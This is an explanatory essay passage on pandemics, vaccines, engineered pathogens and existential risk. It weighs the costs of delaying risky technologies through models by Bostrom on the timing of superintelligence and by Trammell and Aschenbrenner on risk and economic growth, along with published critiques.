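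Inoculation used live smallpox, so a patient with a mild case could give a neighbour a fatal one. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner replaced the live smallpox with cowpox, a related virus that protects against smallpox but cannot cause it. His method, vaccination, was so much safer that Britain banned inoculation in 1840.

Eradicating smallpox took much longer than inventing the vaccine. Early vaccines spoiled in the heat, and manufacturers could not freeze-dry them in large quantities until the 1950s. Smallpox still infected at least 10 million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign. Health workers began to search for every case and vaccinate the people around it, rather than relying on mass vaccination. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

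Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and one vaccination protected people for years. Influenza is much harder to eradicate because it circulates in wild birds, resembles other illnesses and changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. But vaccines can save many lives without eradicating a disease. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination programmes against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, including about 94 million through measles vaccines. Nearly all the people saved were children under five, and most would have died of familiar diseases, not in a new pandemic.

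### How many lives the Covid-19 vaccines saved

The first person outside a clinical trial received a Covid-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented over the next twelve months. For each of 185 countries and territories, they used the number of deaths to work out how readily the virus had spread at each point in the pandemic. They then modelled the same epidemic without vaccines and compared the deaths. The difference was 14.4 million using officially reported deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year and include people with undiagnosed infections.

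In 2025 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccination saved far fewer lives, 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Their estimate covers almost four years of vaccination instead of one, so the disagreement is even larger than it looks. According to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025), a news report republished by a European HIV organisation, Ioannidis thinks the earlier estimates used too high a death rate among infected people, overstated the vaccines' effectiveness and made too little allowance for how quickly protection fades. The death rate affects the result directly, because preventing an infection that is half as likely to kill saves half as many lives.

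Watson and colleagues also assumed that the underlying rate of transmission would have been the same without vaccines. But many governments lifted their restrictions because people were getting vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Some of the 19.8 million would then have survived anyway, but with longer lockdowns. Watson and colleagues did not correct for this because they thought such reactions were too hard to predict.

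Vaccines can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of the virus, but this explains little of the gap. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million to the direct protection of vaccinated people, which is still six times Ioannidis's total. Their figure probably overstates how many more people would really have died without vaccines. Ioannidis's may be too low, since other researchers have argued that his earlier estimates of the death rate from infection were too low. On either estimate, the vaccines saved millions of people.

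Timing also mattered. HealthDay (2025) reports Ioannidis's estimate that 82% of the people saved were vaccinated before their first infection. A vaccine that arrived after most people had caught the virus would have saved far fewer. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues calculate that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the WHO's target of 40% coverage. Faster research would not have saved them, because the vaccine already existed.

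### Whether a natural pandemic could kill everyone

To cause extinction by itself, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached, and no known disease does both. The influenza of 1918 came fairly close to reaching everyone. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* puts the share of people infected at over half, and Humphreys puts it at nearly everyone, including people in very isolated communities. But the great majority recovered. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever pass it to each other.

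In the worst case on record, the indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90% in little more than a century after 1492. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to people with no immunity to them, and war, forced labour and famine made the epidemics deadlier. Millions of people across the two continents still survived.

Disease rarely wipes out animal species either. In a 2009 review, Smith, Acevedo-Whitehouse and Pedersen found that it had contributed to 3.7% of known extinctions since 1500. One likely victim was Maclear's rat, which lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Around 1900, ships brought black rats that carried a blood parasite, and the native rats soon disappeared. A skin fungus that people have carried around the world has done far more damage. In 2019, scientists linked it to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. Both pathogens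 could survive in other animals after killing their victims. Many of the lost species also had very small ranges, whereas people live almost everywhere, but a disease with an animal host could keep returning to the human survivors.

The curve that Marani and colleagues fitted has no upper limit on how intense an epidemic can be. In a conference abstract with the same title as their article, they extended it to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population, and estimated that one should now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. They assumed that people would need a year to develop a vaccine and start distributing it. To kill half of humanity in that year, a disease would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in the data. Nobody knows whether the curve holds for diseases that intense. Even a disease that killed 90% of humanity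 would leave 800 million people alive.

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about pandemics than about asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to derive ceilings on extinction risk, but these hold only for risks that have not grown, and modern travel has helped diseases spread. If only the 500 years since ships connected the continents count as evidence about pandemics in a connected world, the standard that gave a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year gives one of about 1 in 217, which is too high to rule out much.

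Frequent travel may also protect people. In a 2019 model by the epidemiologist Robin Thompson and colleagues, it spreads mild strains widely, and people who catch them become partly immune to related, more dangerous strains. That immunity would not help against an entirely new kind of virus. The best reasons to doubt that a natural pandemic could cause extinction are therefore biological. No known disease is both contagious and deadly enough to do so, and epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect.

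### How natural a natural outbreak is

Few pandemics are strictly natural risks. Traders' ships carried the plague around the Mediterranean. Measles probably descends from a cattle virus that infected people who kept herds, and it could persist only once cities were large enough for births to keep providing new hosts. Humphreys studied the American army's experience in 1918 to learn what made people so vulnerable to influenza and to the bacterial pneumonia that followed.

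In *Pandemic*, Sonia Shah explains how microbes emerge and spread by pointing to social changes such as travel, filth and crowds (reviewed in Nuzzo, 2016). Farming and forest clearance also bring people into contact with animals that carry viruses new to humans. In Malaysia in the late 1990s, fruit bats fed on trees that farmers had planted beside their pigsties. The bats infected the pigs with Nipah virus, the pigs infected the farm workers, and more than 100 people died.

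Such outbreaks may be getting more common. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019 and finds that they became more frequent in many poorer countries, although better reporting could explain some of the rise. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often as now, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would be expected once every 127 years instead of once every 400.

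This complicates the exposure argument, because people can make pandemics rarer without inventing anything. Malaysian farmers, for example, can plant their fruit trees away from the pigs. Economic growth lowers pandemic risk by paying for laboratories and hospitals, but it also raises that risk by paying for roads into the forest and larger, more crowded farms.

### The same knowledge can make a pandemic worse

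Vaccine researchers want to know how a pathogen enters cells and which changes would let it escape the immune system. Anyone who wanted to build a worse pathogen would need much of the same knowledge, so biologists call such research "dual use". In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but the same method would probably produce smallpox itself.

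The eradication of smallpox has made any release of the virus more dangerous. Governments stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people alive today have no immunity to it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later defected, the Soviet Union produced smallpox by the tonne in the 1980s. Laboratories have also released diseases by accident. In 1978, a year after the last natural infection, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed the photographer Janet Parker.

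An attempt to protect people from flu may have started the 1977 influenza pandemic. The virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although flu viruses would normally have changed a great deal by 1977. The most likely explanation is that someone released a frozen sample, either in a laboratory accident or in a vaccine trial that went wrong. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory.

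Deliberate design could also produce pathogens that evolution has not. Evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person could try to combine high lethality with easy spread and a long period without symptoms. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. The immune systems of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria.

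### Estimates of natural and engineered risk

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answers for pandemics were:

| Outcome before 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million deaths | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | 5% | 10% |
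| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was more likely than an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely to kill everyone. Ord estimates an even larger difference in *The Precipice*, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones.

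All these figures are educated guesses, and the ones for engineered pandemics are especially uncertain because nobody has ever seen one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts gave a median chance of 1% that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.01%, which is no higher than Ord's figure for natural pandemics. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is far too high for the evidence behind it. Few people want to kill everyone, and those who try may lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected an apocalypse, sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless vaccine strain.

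Premise 1 of the exposure argument is well supported if it concerns mass death. Marani and colleagues estimate that the chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 within the next century is about 22%, roughly 2,000 times Ord's estimate of the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe. Premise 2 also holds for mass death, because vaccines have saved many millions of people, though new technology only helps those it reaches. Both premises are weak for extinction. Nature seems unlikely to produce a disease that kills everyone, so technology has little natural risk to remove, and the same technology could help someone create such a disease.

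## What a delay costs, counted in two ways

Premise 4 of the exposure argument compares the harm of longer exposure with the harm that a delay prevents. The result depends on whether one counts the risk to humanity's survival or the deaths of people now alive. Waiting several decades adds very little natural risk to humanity's survival, but the natural dangers to people now alive include ageing and ordinary disease, which can kill an enormous number of them during the wait.

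### The break-even rule

Suppose that nature has a chance r of ending humanity each year, and that a new technology would remove a share f of this risk. If people delay the technology for D years, they run an extra risk of about f × r × D. The delay also gives them time to make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the transition risk without the delay and p_D the transition risk after it. The delay improves humanity's chance of survival when

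p₀ − p_D > f × r × D.

This follows from the earlier formula for surviving both dangers. People who adopt at once survive with probability 1 − p₀, and people who wait, with probability e^(−frD) × (1 − p_D). The natural risk that the technology cannot remove is the same either way, so it drops out. For small risks, e^(−frD) is almost exactly 1 − frD, so waiting gives better odds if transition risk falls by more than frD × (1 − p_D). The simple rule leaves out the factor (1 − p_D), so it requires a slightly larger fall in transition risk than is necessary.

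The three ceilings on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival give these results for a technology that would remove all natural risk (f = 1):

| Natural risk per year | Extra risk from a 50-year delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.006 percentage points | 8,700 years |
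| 1 in 87,000 | 0.06 percentage points | 870 years |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.36 percentage points | 140 years |

At the middle ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile even if it only cut the transition risk from 5% to 4.9%. In the first section's example, with a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% left humanity worse off. At 1 in 87,000, the same delay adds only about 0.01 percentage points of natural risk, and the 0.5 points it removes from the transition risk are more than forty times that.

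The true figures are probably lower still. On Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks, a fifty-year delay adds 0.005 percentage points of risk, or 0.01 with his separate estimate for natural pandemics. Setting f at 1 also favours the exposure argument, since f is close to zero for a ban on bird-flu experiments. Only something like a very advanced AI might protect people from asteroids, eruptions and epidemics alike.

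The rule is less reassuring in three cases. For pandemics, the ceiling is much weaker, at about 1 in 217 per year, so a fifty-year delay could add as much as 20 percentage points of risk, although the biology of disease suggests the true risk is far lower. If the technology would also prevent human-made disasters such as nuclear war, r has to include those too, which makes it much larger. A delay that nobody uses to make the technology safer fails the test however small the natural risk is.

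### A delay that never ends

A permanent halt would eventually make natural extinction certain, but only after a very long time. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity has an even chance of lasting another 60,000 years, and extinction becomes 99% likely only after 400,000 years. At 1 in 870,000, both periods are ten times as long. At 1 in 14,000, they are about 10,000 and 64,000 years.

The exposure argument is therefore right about a permanent halt, at least for anyone who cares about a future that distant, but it gives little reason to object to a temporary one. A century-long halt would add about 0.1 percentage points of natural risk at the middle ceiling.

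However, Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a brief moratorium on AI could become permanent, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the people in charge are never very old or very ill, so they always stand to gain from waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same interest has replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more worried about a world in which a single international body controls the timing.

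This possibility changes the break-even rule, because never developing advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe. If a delay has a chance q of becoming permanent, one should then add roughly q to f × r × D. A 1% chance of permanence would be about 17 times the natural risk from a fifty-year delay at the middle ceiling. The greatest risk a delay poses to humanity's long-term prospects may therefore be that people never end it.

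### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His starting point looks like an argument for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

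Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay technology by years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it, which is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, a delay would have to be longer than ten million years to be as bad as that 1% risk.

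The claim depends on some demanding premises. Humanity must be able to settle other star systems, and likely to do so if it avoids catastrophe. The people who live there must have lives worth living. Creating such people must be good, and the value of doing so must keep growing roughly in proportion to their number. Lives in the distant future must also count about as much as lives now. Bostrom says his view of the loss allows some discounting of the future, but the ten-million-year figure is very sensitive to it. If value shrinks by 0.1% for each year of delay, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only about ten years.

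His figure also covers only the value lost by starting late and leaves out the chance that humanity dies out from natural causes during the wait. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity's chance of surviving for ten million years would be about 1 in 100,000. Once natural risk is included, the limit on delay is the one in the last column of the table above, so a one-point reduction justifies a delay of hundreds or thousands of years. This is consistent with Bostrom's general advice to minimise existential risk, because extinction by a volcano is also an existential catastrophe.

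### The deaths of people now alive

On the *person-affecting view*, what matters is how well life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway, not whether more people come to exist. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that extinction would still be terrible on this view, because each living person would lose perhaps 40 years of life on average. But he thought this loss would be roughly comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. He added that new technology might let some people alive today live extremely long lives, which would give them a strong reason to want it soon.

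Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure disease and reverse ageing. In every year without it, many people would then die whom it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 3.1 billion in fifty years. By comparison, the 0.06% extra extinction risk from a fifty-year delay amounts to about 5 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

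Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many years of better health. She might reasonably accept a risk that would be absurd for a healthy person to take.

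His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If it worked, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. With that risk for life, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

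(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

The chance of success, 1 − p, must therefore be greater than 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%, so p can be as high as 97%.

Most of that tolerance comes from the assumed cure for ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, and the rest still had 40 years left, average remaining life would rise only to 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 25%. Unequal access is a realistic concern, since few people in poor countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine a year after the first doses.

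### How long to wait for a safer launch

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of a fatal launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 1 person in 40 dies each year. If the launch comes after t years, people's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁.

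Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and P(t) is the risk at launch. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the number they can expect to live afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die before the launch or because of it.

Expected life is greatest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

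P* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s),

where s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and P* is about 19%. People should then launch as soon as the risk reaches 19%, or immediately if it is already lower. The starting risk affects only how long this takes:

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
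|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out an error in the paper's table, and 31.4 years is the corrected figure.

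Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. The wait is also short when progress is fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

Bostrom then adds more considerations, which change the figures more than the general pattern. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of 8 months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so Bostrom also lets each additional year count for somewhat less than the last. The best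 wait is then 1.1 years.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. With risk still falling by 10% a year, the formula for P* gives about 48% for someone with ten years left to live and about 13% for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait.

### Why the two counts disagree

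The survival count uses almost the same equation, but replaces the death rate of 1 in 40 with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 and assumes that the technology would remove that risk completely. If transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 1 in 9,000. That would take about 71 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's basic model. According to Bostrom, a 2021 paper by Binder uses a similar model, in which people should launch once the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

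Both calculations use the same technology, danger and rate of progress. Most people alive today would die during the 71-year wait. Their deaths make up nearly all of the loss from waiting in the life-year count, but don't matter in the survival count as long as their children and grandchildren carry on. The loss of everyone who could have been born after a fatal launch is decisive in the survival count and is left out of the life-year count. Better estimates of natural risk would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which losses matter.

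### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, because they can then study the system itself. In his examples, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for five years after that. The best pause often lasts between four and sixteen months, and never more than 6.3 years.

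These assumptions can favour speeding up development. In one example, developers would normally need ten years to build the system, and the starting risk is 20%. If they could work as fast as they liked, the best plan would be to launch 8.7 years earlier than normal, after a pause of about sixteen months. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he chose these rates of progress rather than measuring them. If researchers could learn just as much from earlier, weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry.

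A late pause also requires developers to stop when they are closest to success. Bostrom thinks a developer with a clear lead could use some of it to take extra precautions, and that such a pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But he notes that nobody leads by more than a few months. He also models safety tests that dangerous systems tend to fail. In this model, the best policy is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, but this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

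Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. One commenter answered that most of these are failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses all pauses, but anyone who proposes one still has to estimate how likely it is to fail.

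Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy in the paper. He explicitly leaves out the interests of possible future generations, along with issues he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### Objections to the life-year count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to counting only people now alive, and also thinks that Bostrom gives too little weight to what those people want. Häggström himself, for example, cares about future generations, but the models give that concern no weight. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and argues that grandparents' wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their parents may roughly cancel out, but he considers only people who are already alive. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return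 for living to 1,000.

Replying to similar criticism in the comments, Bostrom said it is useful to work out what different moral positions imply, and that several of his earlier papers did this for views that count future people. He also thinks governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but many people hold a view between those two.

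Even a little concern for future generations changes the results considerably. The reader who found the error in the table supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. This would reduce their remaining life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If they gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom's basic table covers.

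The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says p could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. The commenter asked whether it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because it would probably leave no one alive, whereas a surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

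Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The commenter answered that the more complicated models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%.

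Bostrom's reply shows that two choices can have the same effect on life expectancy without being equally acceptable. But this also weakens his case for an early launch. If it matters whether people cause deaths or merely allow them, launching a machine that may kill everyone could be worse than failing to cure the same number of people, even if the life-year count is the same for both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, deny that people must choose between launching it soon and dying of the usual causes. They point out in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that researchers can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, with help from AI built for specific tasks. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They are almost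 certain that superintelligence built any time soon would kill everyone, so they think an early launch would also be bad for people who are already dying.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, doubling people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years would raise the best wait from 8 months to 6.6 years. But in the comments he noted that research on ageing has advanced slowly so far, and that very few people choose to have their bodies preserved. Another commenter complained that the paper considers the effects of better medicine but never estimates how likely it is without superintelligence. This is a serious omission, because the life-year count attributes deaths to a delay that other research might prevent.

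The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to accept the risk, but launching a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked sick people whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure. One commenter who supports Bostrom's approach stressed that a pause would also gravely harm billions of people. Nobody has asked those people either, but the lack of consent to a pause does not give a few developers the right to choose for everyone.

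### Technologies that would not cure ageing

In the life-year count, delay does so much harm because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could prevent most deaths. Most technologies would prevent far fewer. During a ten-year ban on bird-flu experiments, for example, an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 would have about a 2.5% chance of occurring, based on an estimate by Marani and colleagues. Such an epidemic would kill about 46 million people in a year at today's population, so the expected toll is about 1.1 million deaths.

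If the experiments would have led to vaccines that prevented 1% of these deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ban would lead to about 11,000 additional deaths in expectation. A 1.1% chance that the experiments would cause an accidental release that killed a million people within the ten years would cancel out this benefit. Either pandemic would have almost no effect on the survival count, because humanity would survive both.

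## When standing still is dangerous because of what we have already built

Nature is so unlikely to end humanity that a delay adds little natural extinction risk. But a government that halts weapons research still has its nuclear missiles, and a ban on new virus experiments does not erase what virologists already know. If these human-made state risks have a high enough hazard rate, premise 4 of the exposure argument could still hold for humanity's survival.

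Estimates of that rate differ widely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume a chance of about 0.1% per year that people cause an existential catastrophe at today's level of technology, which is 87 times the middle ceiling on natural extinction risk. They chose 0.1% to match a figure in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy. Stern assumed that figure, rather than measuring it, to decide how much weight to give future generations. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is far lower, at 1 in 1,000 per century.

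| Danger | Risk per year | Extra risk from a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nature (middle ceiling) | 1 in 87,000 | 0.06 percentage points |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7 percentage points |
| All human-made dangers (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 percentage points |

The last column assumes that the delayed technology would have removed the danger entirely. The figure for engineered pandemics probably overstates the danger of standing still, because Ord's estimate covers the coming century and so includes pathogens that nobody can make yet.

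Premise 2, that technology removes the danger, also needs another look, because people can reduce some man-made dangers by agreement, which they cannot do with an asteroid. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, mainly because of treaties and the end of the Cold War. Disarmament has limits, since people still know how to build the weapons, and with pathogens the knowledge is most of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention vaccines, early detection of new diseases and advances in game theory as ways progress could help.

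### Less time at each dangerous stage

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A level may be dangerous because many people can engineer pathogens, or fairly safe because doctors can detect and treat new diseases quickly. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which technology advances through that level, cumulative risk is

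H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ v(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving throughout is e^(−H). In words, one multiplies the hazard rate at each level by the time people spend there, then adds up the results. Here is an invented example with three stages, after which the hazard rate falls to zero:

| Stage | Hazard per year | Years at normal speed | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
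| 1. Today | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2. Most dangerous | 0.4% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3. Safer | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chance of survival | | | 74% | 86% |

Going twice as fast halves the risk at every stage. Hurrying through only the first stage also helps, although it might look reckless at the time. People would reach the most dangerous stage, and their yearly risk would quadruple, after 25 years instead of 50. But they would also leave that stage sooner, and cumulative risk would fall from 0.30 to 0.275.

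A ten-year pause in the first stage adds 0.01 to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of survival from 74.1% to 73.3%. The same pause in the second stage adds 0.04 and lowers the chance of survival to 71.2%. The second stage is the worst time to pause in this model, though people would probably be most tempted to pause then.

A permanent halt in the first stage would seem safe for a long time, because cumulative risk would take 300 years to reach 0.30, the total for the whole journey at normal speed. It would then keep growing without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about the past. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but people sent back to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If they were sent back often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

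Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out technology's effect on natural risk and say that including it would only strengthen their result. The result would be only slightly stronger, because the strictest ceiling on natural risk they cite from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is 1 in 870,000 per year, less than 1/800 of the human-made hazard rate they assume for today.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

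The three-stage example simply assumes that the danger ends. In a second model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. Here people can give up some of what they could consume in order to be safer, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of potential consumption that they keep, and c is a constant, the hazard rate is

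δ = c × A^α × x^β.

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people keep consuming the same share of output, while halving that share cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. If technology doubled and people spent the entire gain on safety, they would consume as much as before and the hazard rate would halve.

As people grow richer, they become willing to pay more for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if they die. Economists call this a wealth effect. Its strength depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in macroeconomics. At that value, someone who consumes four times as much gains an eighth as much from one more dollar.

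People in the model therefore at first adopt every profitable technology, and the hazard rate rises. Later they spend more and more on safety, and the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

The simulation starts in 1949, with a hazard rate of about 0.02% per year. The rate reaches 0.1% today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049. From today, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a human-made existential catastrophe forever. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% per year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters to produce today's rate and a peak around 2049, so these figures are not forecasts.

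If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth in the future can also reduce risk today, because people who expect a richer future have more to protect and so have reason to be more careful.

This good outcome requires a wealth effect strong enough that γ is greater than 1. If γ is lower, people keep valuing further consumption so highly that the hazard rate never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Even if γ is 1.5, people must be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume a century after they start spending on safety, although they still consume more than when they started.

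Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice because it omits losses such as the profits companies lose to regulation. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

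The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, explains why rich societies might still underspend on safety. When one country makes its laboratories safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Companies that develop a dangerous technology keep much of the profit but bear little of the risk. The model leaves out these problems because it assumes that a single planner makes all the decisions.

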